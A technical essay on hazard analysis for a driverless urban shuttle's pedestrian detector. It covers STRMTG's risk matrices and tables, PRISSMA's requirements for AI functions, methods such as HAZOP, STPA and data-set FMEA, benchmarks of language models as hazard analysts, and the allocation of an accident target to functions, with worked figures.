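An acceptable risk needs no further measures. The makers must eliminate an unacceptable risk, or at least reduce it. They must also reduce a tolerable risk to an acceptable level, unless the necessary measures would call the system's existence into question. In that case, they may accept the risk, but they must say so in the conclusions of the safety demonstration and monitor the risk in service. When choosing measures, the makers should first try to avoid the hazardous situation, then to make it rarer, and only then to make the accident less severe.

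The matrix contains a class E0 that the exposure scale does not define. It also rates a scenario with G3, E4 and Ev0 as unacceptable, although the factor for Ev0 is zero, which would make the calculated accident frequency zero.

A bigger problem for the shuttle is that the matrix doesn't account for how often the hazardous situation arises. If the makers retrain the detector so that it misses half as many pedestrians, severity, exposure and avoidability stay the same, and so does the result. In a footnote to its worked examples, STRMTG says that an assessment of the remaining risk must also take the frequency of the hazardous situation into account. The matrix is therefore useful for sorting scenarios at the start and for assessing risks without usable accident data. Such data exist for collisions, and a numerical target better measures the benefit of an improved detector.

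### The shuttle's row in each table

Here is the deductive row for the man on the crossing, set vertically to fit the page. "HS-1" is an invented reference number.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accident | 1.1, collision with a pedestrian on a crossing |
| Road section | Urban street with a marked pedestrian crossing |
| Movements | The shuttle approaches at its normal speed; a man is crouching on the crossing |
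| Context | Sun low behind the crossing |
| Hazardous situation | HS-1: shuttle does not yield |
| People exposed | The pedestrian; standing passengers if the shuttle brakes hard at the last moment |
| Component | Camera detector |
| Type of cause | Functional insufficiency |
| Cause | Feared event "pedestrian not detected", from a functional insufficiency of the camera detector at low sun |
| Initial rating | G3, E4, Ev3: unacceptable |
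| Approach | Explicit analysis with a numerical target |
| Safety requirements | Detect people in any posture at low sun; slow down before the crossing; keep the view of it clear; restrict the service at critical hours; keep the camera clean |
| Final rating | Open until there is evidence that the requirements work |

The ratings are G3 because the pedestrian could die and E4 because the weakness is permanent. Ev3 is the cautious choice because the pedestrian is looking for his keys, and a remote supervisor who happened to see him would have very little time to act.

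The inductive row reaches the same hazardous situation from the other side.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | 1.1.1.1, detect objects |
| Malfunction | Functional insufficiency: pedestrian not detected by the camera detector at low sun |
| Hazardous situation | HS-1: shuttle does not yield |
| Scene | As in the deductive row |
| Accident | 1.1, collision with a pedestrian on a crossing |
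| Other effects | Late detection, emergency stop, shuttle standing across the crossing |
| Initial rating | G3, E4, Ev3: unacceptable |
| Approach | Explicit analysis with a numerical target |
| Share of the accident target | Blank until the allocation |
| Integrity level | None for this cause; the row for a broken camera has one |
| Safe state | Shuttle at a standstill before the crossing |

### A row that says only "perception fails"

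If the analyst had written "perception fails" as the cause, the row would still show the right accident and severity, but it would leave out information that the people doing later analyses will need. The short entry is defensible, because STRMTG wants these tables to stay at the level of the whole system and leaves component detail to those later analyses. There is also not much more to write before the designers have chosen any sensors.

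The word "fails" suggests broken equipment and remedies for it, such as self-tests, a higher integrity level or a spare camera. But a spare camera would face the same sun, and if its pictures went to the same detector, the detector would probably miss the same man. The exposure rating may also be wrong, since a breakdown that ends in a quick stop can justify a lower class than a permanent weakness.

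"Perception fails" could mean that the detector misses a pedestrian or that it marks one who is not there. Reducing one error often increases the other. If the developers lower the confidence score at which the software accepts a mark, the shuttle will miss fewer people but brake for shadows more often.

If the row doesn't mention the low sun, the people who use it later won't know which pictures to collect for training, what time of day to test, or which crossings on the route need attention. The resulting requirement will be something like "perception shall be reliable", which no test can confirm or refute.

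STRMTG's own examples also have this problem. In one, an automated vehicle enters an intersection at a red light and hits another car. The cause cell lists electronic failure, functional insufficiency and mechanical failure together, and the whole scenario gets a single exposure class, E3. If the vehicle misread red lights because of a permanent weakness, the guide's own rule would point to E4, whose factor is ten times higher. In a similar example for the inductive table, less than 10% of running time seems low for a town, according to a comment in the exposure cell. STRMTG states that the ratings in these examples are not reference values, and projects should not use them as such.

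It seems best to give each kind of cause its own row from the start, even if the early rows contain only "pedestrian missed, equipment broken" and "pedestrian missed, equipment working". Analysts can add the camera, the detector and the sun once they know the architecture.

### Checking each table against the other

Carrying each risk over to the other table can reveal new scenarios. The shuttle's analyst takes the cause "pedestrian not detected" from the deductive row, finds function 1.1.1.1 in the inductive table, and asks what else this malfunction could cause. For example, the shuttle could pull away from a stop while somebody is bending down in front of it. This scenario involves a different road section and different movements, so it needs its own row in the deductive table.

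The check in the other direction might start with a false detection, which makes the shuttle brake hard when nobody is there. STRMTG rates excessive braking in two rows. With a car following at a normal distance, the rating is G1, E4, Ev2. With a car abnormally close behind, it is G1, E3, Ev3, because this situation is less common but harder for the other driver to deal with. The factors multiply to 0.1 in both cases. STRMTG assumes in both rows that the passengers are seated and belted. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the analyst would also check whether false detections are listed among the causes of accident 2.1, a fall inside the vehicle. If only slippery floors and missing handrails are listed, the table is incomplete.

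The comparison can also reveal requirements that conflict. STRMTG warns that a standard chosen to prevent passenger falls might limit deceleration to less than the shuttle needs to avoid a collision. The shuttle could brake earlier and more gently, but the detector would then have to recognise pedestrians from further away. This stricter requirement on the detector comes from the need to keep passengers on their feet, so an analyst who read only the pedestrian row would not see the reason for it.

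The cross-check only copies known risks from one table to the other, so if nobody thinks of low sun, it will be missing from both.

### What PRISSMA wants in the file

*Support to Validation and Approval* (Douchain and Arbaretier, 2023), PRISSMA's deliverable 8.3, describes what a company should be able to show when it applies for approval. Its abstract presents it as an initial reflection. The company should show that it carried out a preliminary hazard analysis and that specialists independent of the design team did the safety work. It should identify all functions, list the ways each can fail and the consequences, give each effect a level of criticality, and add measures until that level is acceptable. The deductive work should also produce a register of dangerous situations.

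They add a safety analysis of the route, and then driving in the real setting to look for rare scenarios that the analysis on paper missed. They also use "covering scenarios", which are demanding enough that protection designed for one also protects against several others. For the shuttle, one might be a person low on the ground against a low sun. This reasoning is fairly safe for brakes, because brakes that stop the shuttle on a wet downhill slope will also stop it on a dry level road. It may not hold for a trained detector, because the scenes it is likely to get wrong need not be the ones that people find hard. Each case that the scenario is meant to cover would therefore need some testing of its own.

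Douchain and Arbaretier also use "inductive" in the rail sense, to mean what STRMTG calls "deductive", so a company that followed both texts literally could produce two deductive tables and no inductive one.

Unlike these demands, the ones specific to AI come under audits and design. For every AI functionality, the company has to file preliminary and detailed risk analyses, the characteristics of the area of use with a justification of the factors that influence performance, and a list of contraindications, meaning conditions in which nobody should use the functionality. It also has to list the rare events in the training and test data, with their frequency and the method used to determine them.

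The preliminary risk analysis of the AI functionality must allow for erroneous input data, whether from faulty sensors, formatting errors, software bugs or cyberattacks. It must cover components, sub-components and the interfaces between them. The company must establish the functionality's failure modes and their consequences, so that users know which residual risks they are accepting. These failure modes should include functional insufficiencies, to use the French term, because otherwise the analysis would again miss cases like the crouching man. STRMTG's two tables do not include cyberattacks.

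Douchain and Arbaretier do not explain how this AI file should connect with the hazard tables for the whole system, but the shuttle's row suggests a way. The cause in that row, people in unusual postures at low sun, should also be listed among the file's rare events, with the number of such pictures in the training and test data. If there are hardly any, the assessor has found the root cause without examining the model's internals. Low sun should also be listed among the factors that influence performance. If the developers cannot make the detector work well enough in low sun, low sun becomes a contraindication, and somebody has to keep the shuttle out of those conditions.

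### From a row to a requirement that somebody meets

The hazard register links the two tables. STRMTG prescribes no layout for it, but the reference number of the hazardous situation is the obvious key because it appears in both tables. The entry for HS-1 would point to the two rows, the requirements that follow from them, the person or organisation responsible for each requirement, and the evidence that they have met it.

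Traceability means that someone can follow these links in either direction. An engineer can start at HS-1 and follow the links to the requirement to detect people in any posture at low sun, then to a specification for the training pictures, and finally to a test report. An engineer who wants to know why the test set contains so many people tying their shoelaces can trace the pictures back to the accident they are meant to prevent. When the team retrains the detector, it can search the register for every row that names the detector and review those rows. If the rows contained only "perception fails", the same search would return either nothing or every row about perception.

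At the design stage, the makers estimate exposure for a generic route. STRMTG also requires them to record these ratings and their basis, so that analysts can later verify that the ratings are conservative enough for the actual route.

Some requirements are beyond the makers' control. The guide gives the example of a traffic light. If the light belongs to the transport system, the makers specify it and cover it in their own safety demonstration. If the town had already installed it for general traffic, the makers can only "export" the requirement, and the organiser of the service is then responsible for making sure it is resolved when the system goes onto the street. For HS-1, the exported requirements apply to the route, the operating rules and the maintenance.

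STRMTG's *Description et analyse de sécurité des parcours prédéfinis pour les STRA* (2024) describes the method for analysing the route. Analysts divide the route into sections with a uniform structure, describe each one with a standard set of descriptors, compare it with the conditions the system was designed for, and deal with any differences. When STRMTG published this version, nobody had used the method in the safety demonstration of a real system.

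Two of its rules affect how the analysis handles low sun. Analysts describe the outward and return journeys separately, which helps because the shuttle may face the sun in one direction and have it behind in the other. They may also group similar sections and analyse one representative of each group. Two crossings with the same layout could then share an analysis even though one approach faces west and the other north. If the north-facing one represented both, the analysis would miss HS-1. STRMTG allows a finer division wherever safety requires it, and analysts have to justify each grouping, so the description should include the compass direction of every approach.

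Meeting the requirement for a clear view of the crossing might mean removing a parking space or a hedge. Somebody else owns the street, usually the local authority, so the organiser of the service may need an agreement with the owner. The route description records the street only as it is when the service opens. It leaves out roadworks because they are temporary, and it does not cover keeping the street in the same condition afterwards. If a tree that shaded the crossing comes down two years later, the shuttle's operators will learn of it only if such an agreement or their own inspections cover it.

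Operating rules can keep the shuttle away from the triggering condition. The sun's position is predictable, so the operator could lower the speed at certain times of day or suspend the service on that stretch. In a comment on its general requirements, STRMTG treats functional insufficiencies that affect safety as departures from the approved domain, to which the vehicle responds by making a safe stop. This can work for low sun, which the shuttle can calculate or measure, but not for the man's posture, because a detector that has missed him will not trigger a stop.

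The last group of requirements applies to maintenance staff. They would have to clean the camera at fixed intervals, because a film of dirt on the lens scatters sunlight, and check the picture after replacing any glass in front of the camera. These rules, like the operating rules, go into the operator's safety management system, which an assessor examines before the service opens and auditors review periodically afterwards.

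Operators can trace events in service back to the tables. STRMTG wants every event in its national database linked to the road configuration where it happened, in the same terms as the route description. If a supervisor reports that a shuttle stopped late at the west-facing crossing one evening in October, the operator can trace the event to the section and then to HS-1, and check whether the rating and the requirements still hold.

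## Which methods find causes that the standard tables miss?

The shuttle's tables include low sun only because somebody thought of it. The checklist term "functional insufficiency" does not suggest sun, posture or any other specific cause. The tables also treat the detector as a single unit that either marks the pedestrian or does not, so their layout does not lead the analyst to causes inside the detector or in the months of work that produced it.

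Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, concluded that the US military's existing methods were inadequate for AI, based on a list of what engineers, commanders and others would need rather than a trial. To work out better tables, they invented a system in which two robots carry a dangerous package to a specific recipient and an image-recognition network takes over the steering near the end of the route. Delivery to a lookalike counts as a catastrophic accident. Their main remedy is to reduce the network's control over the outcome. This may well make the system safer, but it does not help anyone find out why the network would confuse two people.

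### Guide words on three levels

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts, called nodes, and lists each node's attributes, such as flow. It then combines every attribute with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of" and "late". For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and the team asks what could cause this, whether it would be dangerous, and how to prevent it. Using the guide words helps the team consider deviations that would not otherwise have occurred to them.

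Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted HAZOP to learned components as HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector. The analysts apply the guide words to the complete system, then to the process of building the model, and then to the model's layers or blocks of layers. They gave some guide words a new meaning, so "less", which could mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data in training. They also added words, such as "incapable" for data that nobody can label and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has changed.

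For the underwater vehicle, "no action" on the link between the camera and the classifier leads to an erratic path in the current. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. In the training process, "wrong label" leads to low accuracy. Inside the model, badly chosen settings for pooling, a step that condenses the picture, can cause the model to lose information about what the picture shows.

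Here are three guide words applied to the shuttle's detector in the same way:

| Guide word | Complete system | Training process | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | The camera link freezes and no new picture arrives | Nobody collects pictures at dusk | After training in steps that were too large, some units output zero for every picture |
| "Part of" | Software crops the bottom of the picture, where a person crouching close to the shuttle would appear | A cleaning script deletes some of the pictures | Pooling condenses the picture until a low figure loses its outline |
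| "Late" | The picture reaches the detector after a delay | Pictures of a rebuilt crossing arrive after training has ended | A crowded scene takes longer to process |

The cleaning script is the most useful find. If it deletes overexposed pictures because they look defective, it would remove many of the pictures in which the sun shines into the lens. Collecting more of them would not help, because the script would delete those too. The row for HS-1 requires the detector to work when the sun is low, but nothing in the row would lead an engineer to the script.

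The findings from inside the model seem weaker. Several of the remedies Qi and colleagues list at this level, such as using more layers or a suitable learning rate, are ordinary advice for training a network and are hard to trace to a particular accident. Qi and colleagues let a team skip this level if it has already dealt with all the hazards on the other two.

Qi and colleagues worked through the example themselves and did not compare the result with ordinary HAZOP or any other method. They also concede that the choice of guide words is subjective. Their method links two levels when the same word appears on both, so the link is lost if one expert writes "incomplete" where another writes "part of". They sketch a network of probabilities as an alternative, but its numbers are only illustrative.

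### Unsafe commands without a broken part

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with control instead of components. Nancy Leveson has developed it since 2004. As Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains, accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, none of which need have failed. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system, and the hazardous states that could lead to those losses.
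2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. Every controller, human or machine, has a "process model", meaning its picture of the thing it controls.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. The command may be missing, it may be wrong in the situation, it may come too early, too late or out of order, or it may stop too soon or last too long.
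4. Work out why the controller would act in this way, for example because feedback is missing or its process model is wrong.

Suppose the shuttle's remote supervisor can release it after an unexplained stop. Releasing it is unsafe when somebody is on the crossing, so the analyst asks why a supervisor would do so. On sunny evenings the detector often marks shadows at this crossing as pedestrians, and the supervisor has already released the shuttle after twenty false stops. The twenty-first stop is for the crouching man. The detector has marked him correctly, the brakes have worked and the video link is up, but the supervisor assumes this is another false stop and sends the shuttle on. An analyst who looked only for reasons why the detector might miss a pedestrian would not find this scenario.

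STPA can also cover the people who build the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to the development and use of three AI systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author carried out all three analyses using published material and meetings with developers. For the image generators, she also used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

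A recurring cause was missing feedback between teams. Model developers often use data that another group collected earlier for its own purposes, and they have no way to give that group feedback. On the shuttle project, the model team might notice that the detector does badly at dusk, while the contractor who drives the camera car never hears about it. Another cause was that safeguards did not keep up as models were retrained or used more widely.

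Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and still miss the danger that a doctor misreads the alarm. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running a second method on the same cases. They say that their list of scenarios is not exhaustive and that the analyst's views affect the results, and they suggest having several analysts compare their lists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a 2025 proposal for developers of the most advanced models, estimates that someone who already works in system safety needs a few weeks of training in STPA, and recommends starting with a narrow pilot.

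### The training data as the object of analysis

Engineers can use a data-set hazard analysis to identify what could be wrong with the training pictures before anyone takes them. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes one for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. A US Army research centre funded the work. The method builds on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a bottom-up table in which engineers list how each part can fail and what follows one level up. In this version, the parts are the sources, samples and attributes of the data, and the effect is what the trained model would get wrong.

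The team does the analysis before collecting data and uses it to decide what to collect. It then compares the data set with the table. If the data set has no pictures for an entry, the team can generate synthetic ones or put a requirement on another part of the system. It reports any remaining gap to the certification authority.

For the shuttle, one attribute would be the direction of the sun relative to the camera. Suppose the camera car drove west every morning and east every evening because of where its depot was. The data set would contain thousands of pictures with low sun, and a count by time of day would show no gap, but the sun would be behind the camera in all of them. The detector would not have been trained on any pictures of a person in front of the sun. An engineer who finds this before collection can fix it by reversing the route.

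Carter and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data set or compared it with another. The method also depends on somebody naming the right attributes, and a table with "lighting" and "weather" but not "posture" would leave out half the problem. But the idea has some support in the automotive industry. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by the self-driving truck developer Torc, points out that an annex of ISO 21448 already calls for an analysis of the offline training process.

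### Language models as analysts

These methods involve a lot of repetitive writing, so engineers have tried using language models for some of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests an open-source tool on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and reports high accuracy in completing individual tasks. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes similar help for products with learned components, whose developers seldom look for hazards in advance.

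The largest test so far had less favourable results. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses by certified engineers in industrial car projects. They gave nine language models a malfunction and a traffic scene, with three solved cases as examples, and asked for the hazardous event, the people at risk, the ratings and the resulting integrity level. On 1,000 test cases, the models named the people at risk almost perfectly. But when another language model graded their causal chains against the experts' versions, the highest average score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader's scores agreed well with those of engineers.

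The ratings were also poor. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached a macro-F1 of 0.261 for the integrity level. A perfect score is 1, and rare classes count as much as common ones. A short set of fixed rules with no language model scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. By comparison, two human reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest.

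Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. The share of cases that needed an integrity level but received none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The models also tended to leave out details of the scene, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In the shuttle's row, they could easily leave out the low sun.

One of the errors involves a situation similar to the shuttle's. A car is already braking from 40 km/h, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged this easy to control, but the model gave it the worst controllability class, which raised the integrity level from B to D. The experts' rating relies on an attentive driver, so anyone using the benchmark to train an assistant for driverless vehicles would have to revisit the answers.

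Wu and colleagues gave the models the same malfunction, unwanted drive force, in every case. The test therefore measures how well a model fills in a given table row, not whether it can propose a row that the engineers had missed. Stronger models have also come out since.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, come closer to addressing missing rows. In their STPA tool, ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a combination. They ran the tool with models from five vendors on automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number of unsafe commands listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4.

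A longer list is not necessarily better, and the study did not check these lists against an expert analysis of the same systems. But the spread shows that the results depend heavily on the model, even when the slots are fixed. One likely reason is that the language model itself draws the control structure. If it omitted the shuttle's remote supervisor, the tool would create no slots for the release command, and the report would still look complete.

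Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool. The hazards they found included a tampered-with system description and a report emailed while the tool's checks still showed errors. The tool now blocks such a report unless an engineer records a reason for sending it.

For the shuttle, a language model seems most useful as a source of suggestions. It could, for example, suggest a worker kneeling to repaint the stripes when asked who might be close to the ground on a crossing. An engineer can judge in a minute whether this is realistic, so a bad suggestion wastes little time. Using the model to rate the risk or determine whether the list is complete is much harder to justify on the present evidence.

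### Comparisons on the same system

Few studies apply two methods to one system and count what each finds. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) does this for a forward collision avoidance system. The system uses radar and a camera to warn the driver, then brakes if the driver does not react. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. Together they identified 30 distinct hazards, only 13 of which were in both lists.

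Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA deliver similar results. The totals and the shares of serious hazards were similar, but a team that used only one method would have missed eight or nine hazards that the other found. Some of the difference may come from the analysts, since one author carried out the STPA for an earlier study, and some STPA hazards were more abstract than their FMEA counterparts.

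A calculation that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found 13 of the 22 STPA hazards, or 59%. If it also found 59% of all hazards, the 21 it found would put the total at about 36, and both methods would have missed five or six. This assumes that a hazard found with one method is no more likely than any other to be found with the second. Obvious hazards are easy to find with either method, so the number missed is probably higher.

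Both methods can also miss the same cause. For a wrong signal from object detection, the STPA table lists malfunctioning sensors and corrupted or delayed communication as causes. It has no entry for software that misreads a good picture, so the crouching man would be missing from this table too. STPA allows for causes in which no part is broken, but an analyst using it can still look only for broken parts.

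In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at random into three groups, who worked with fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes), FMEA and STPA. The students analyzed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA led to a larger number of distinct software safety requirements but took longer. None of the systems had a learned component, and a count of requirements does not show how many would have prevented an accident.

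Other comparisons also tend to favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a study of an aircraft wheel brake in which Leveson and colleagues found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, though Leveson is not a neutral judge because STPA is her own method. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from a list of functions, as the French inductive table does. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) looks at automatic emergency braking, but it uses a model of how people come to accept a technology, which provides little evidence about missed hazards.

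This evidence is limited for a trained detector. It gives some reason to use STPA alongside the standard tables, but it does not show how many more causes of detection errors a team would find with HILLS or a data-set analysis.

### Can the list ever be complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts cannot use them to prove that a list of causes is complete. A HAZOP team covers only the nodes and guide words it has chosen, and STPA analysts cover only the control structure they have drawn. Leveson writes that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, and it surely finds some, but nobody can tell from the list how many remain.

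One option is to combine methods, which is supported by the two lists of 21 and 22 hazards that together gave 30. The gain should be larger when the methods start from different places. On the shuttle, the guide words led to a cleaning script and STPA led to a tired supervisor, and neither method would easily have found the other's result. But merging the lists takes some care. An early version of the tool by Tetteh and colleagues compared items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement between language models that had only given the same controller different names. Matching by shared words still missed many pairs that a comparison by meaning found.

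Scenario libraries let a team use what others have already found. CV-HAZOP, a list of hazards for computer vision, had 1,469 entries when Carter and colleagues recommended it as a model for data-set analysis. No shuttle team would think of that many alone. But a general library doesn't include local details, such as one approach on the shuttle's route facing west, and a team that has worked through every entry may be tempted to stop looking.

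Testing can reveal causes that nobody listed and, unlike the standard tables, gives some idea of how incomplete the list still is. Suppose engineers record 60 cases in which the system missed a pedestrian during test drives, sort them by cause, and find that six causes occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of causes seen once by the number of observations. This gives 6/60, so about one in ten further misses would have a cause not yet on the list. If that share falls as testing continues, the team has a reason to believe that its list is nearly good enough.

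The objection is therefore correct, but the standard tables are just as incomplete, so it is not a reason to prefer them. It does mean a team should not treat a long list of causes as evidence of safety. Engineers can count missed pedestrians in a test even if nobody has listed the cause, provided the test includes the conditions that produce the miss. The team needs the hazard analysis to choose those conditions. If all the test drives take place at midday in June, the engineers will record no misses from low sun, and their estimate of what remains will be too low.

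## How does an accident target become a target for each function?

The shuttle's inductive row for the missed pedestrian still has a blank cell for the share of the accident target. To fill it, the engineers divide the highest acceptable rate of fatal collisions for the whole system among the hazardous situations, then divide each situation's share among the functions that can cause it. STRMTG describes the calculation in chapter 7 of its technical guide.

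An accident target (*objectif global de sécurité*, OGS) applies to one type of accident, such as collisions, over the whole domain of use. It is a number of accidents per kilometre or per hour, with the kilometres or hours of all the vehicles added together. STRMTG counts accidents rather than victims, so a collision that kills three people counts once. To account for severity, there are separate targets for accidents that could kill and accidents that could only injure. A project can also set targets for smaller groups of accidents, such as collisions at intersections, if it has enough data on them.

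Suppose the shuttle's target is 2×10⁻⁷ fatal collisions per hour, or one every five million hours. (All figures for the shuttle are invented.) A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, could then average one fatal collision every ten years.

### The accident records behind the target

The French reference rates come from police records for 2015 to 2019. The police fill in a form for every accident on a road open to the public that involves a vehicle and leaves at least one person in need of care. An accident counts as fatal if someone dies within 30 days. In an annex to the guide, STRMTG calculates accident rates per kilometre travelled and gives factors for correcting them. The table shows the rates before and after correction.

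| Type of traffic | Fatal, raw | Fatal, corrected | Injury only, raw | Injury only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89×10⁻⁹ | 3.8×10⁻¹⁰ | 3.89×10⁻⁸ | 2.3×10⁻⁸ |
| National roads | 7.92×10⁻⁹ | 1.6×10⁻⁹ | 9.18×10⁻⁸ | 6.2×10⁻⁸ |
| Other roads | 6.31×10⁻⁹ | 1.3×10⁻⁹ | 1.07×10⁻⁷ | 7.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Urban public transport | 2.84×10⁻⁸ | 5.7×10⁻⁹ | 5.77×10⁻⁷ | 1.2×10⁻⁷ |

A comparison with a separate register for the Rhône area showed that many non-fatal accidents are missing from the national police records. One correction therefore multiplies the non-fatal rates by 2.9 on motorways and 3.4 on the other roads. Urban public transport needs no such correction.

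The other correction multiplies every rate by 0.2. Accident records include drivers who were drunk, tired or speeding, but the reference for an automated vehicle is a competent and careful driver. STRMTG adds that the driver of a transport service is a professional, which raises the standard further. The factor also allows for the EU's medium-term goal of reducing road accidents. STRMTG does not say how much each reason contributes to the 0.2, so it is hard to say whether 0.3 or 0.1 would have been just as defensible. With this factor, "globally at least equivalent" means a fifth of the recorded rate for collisions. Makers can add a further safety margin, for example because the system is new.

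The shuttle most resembles a city bus. At an average of 20 km/h, the corrected rate for urban public transport is about 1.1×10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour, so the invented target allows nearly twice as many fatal accidents as the French figures would support at that speed. The row for "other roads" would give only 2.5×10⁻⁸. Buses spend more of their time among pedestrians, but part of the gap probably comes from how crashes are counted. A crash between two cars seems to count once against the combined kilometres of both, while a crash between a bus and a car counts in full against the bus. STRMTG lets projects combine rows, or use other data that are recognised and statistically representative. This choice of reference can change the target by a factor of four or more, so an assessor should check it closely.

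The EU regulation on automated driving systems gives a similar figure in a footnote, but for deaths rather than accidents: 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that this figure is only an example and that manufacturers may derive a more suitable one for their own service. In a later addendum, also titled *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) point out that the regulation requires evidence for each safety-relevant scenario as well as an overall target. Specific targets are optional in the French method.

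All these rates are averages, so the shuttle might meet its target over a year and still be far too dangerous at one west-facing crossing on clear October evenings. STRMTG requires makers to deal with such cases separately, for example by changing the layout or excluding some weather from the domain of use.

### Accidents that the calculation leaves out

Accident records cover every cause, but the allocation covers only malfunctions of electrical and electronic components, including their software. The makers therefore subtract the accidents that such a calculation cannot describe. STRMTG puts these into four groups:

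- failures of mechanical parts, such as a broken axle;
- mechanical parts that work as built but were not specified or designed well enough;
- human and organisational errors, such as a skipped maintenance check;
- accidents that a competent and careful driver could not have avoided either, as when another car runs into the back of a shuttle waiting at a red light.

These accidents still get requirements, but without a failure rate. The makers rely on design rules, tests, inspections, maintenance and audits to reduce them.

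Nobody yet has good figures for how much to subtract from the target of an automated system. STRMTG accepts an expert estimate at first, and wants manufacturers to follow up with data from operation. Old records help only to a limited extent because they describe vehicles with drivers. In a driverless shuttle, some mistakes that a driver used to make become electronic malfunctions, and remote supervisors can make new mistakes.

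The shuttle's experts estimated the share at 50%, which leaves 1×10⁻⁷ fatal collisions per hour. An estimate of 30% would have left 1.4×10⁻⁷, and 70% would have left 0.6×10⁻⁷. Every figure further down changes in proportion to this remainder. Overestimating the share is safer than underestimating it, because it leaves a lower permitted rate for the electronics.

### The formulas and the shuttle's figures

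The allocation uses four formulas. The French guide takes most of its abbreviations from English. The first formula limits the hazardous situations, numbered i:

Σᵢ (TFRᵢ × FRRᵢ) ≤ accident target

TFRᵢ is the tolerable rate of hazardous situation i, in occurrences per hour. FRRᵢ is the risk reduction factor (*facteur de réduction du risque*), which is the probability that the situation ends in the accident. It has two parts:

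FRRᵢ = E × Ev

E (exposure) is the probability that the traffic situation needed for the accident is present when the hazardous situation arises. Despite its name, Ev (avoidability) is the probability that the people involved do *not* avoid the accident, so a higher value is worse.

The next formula divides each hazardous situation among the functions, numbered j, that can cause it:

Σⱼ TFDRᵢⱼ = TFRᵢ, if the functions are independent

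TFDRᵢⱼ is the tolerable rate at which function j malfunctions and so brings about situation i. Finally, the engineers divide each function's rate by the origin of the malfunction:

TFDRⱼ = TFFRⱼ + TFIRⱼ

TFFRⱼ is the tolerable rate of failures, where something has broken. TFIRⱼ is the tolerable rate of functional insufficiencies, where nothing has.

For the shuttle, the analysts found five hazardous situations that could end in a fatal collision, and they gave each an equal share of the accident target. One of them is HS-1, "shuttle does not yield".

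| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accident target, fatal collisions | From accident records | 2×10⁻⁷ per hour |
| After the subtraction | Half of the target | 1×10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Collisions that HS-1 may cause | 1×10⁻⁷ ÷ 5 | 2×10⁻⁸ per hour |
| FRR of HS-1 | 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.02 |
| TFR of HS-1 | 2×10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.02 | 1×10⁻⁶ per hour |
| TFDR of perception | 40% of 1×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁷ per hour |
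| TFFR of perception (failures) | A quarter of 4×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁷ per hour |
| TFIR of perception (insufficiencies) | Three quarters of 4×10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁻⁷ per hour |

Dividing by 0.02 raises the allowed rate, because if only one case of HS-1 in fifty ends in a fatal collision, HS-1 may happen fifty times as often as the collision. The 60% not allocated to perception goes to the functions that decide on the braking and carry it out. The blank cell in the inductive row, which concerns an insufficiency, can now be filled in with 3×10⁻⁷ per hour. This rate applies to perception as a whole, and the resulting requirement for the trained detector depends on the other sensors and checks.

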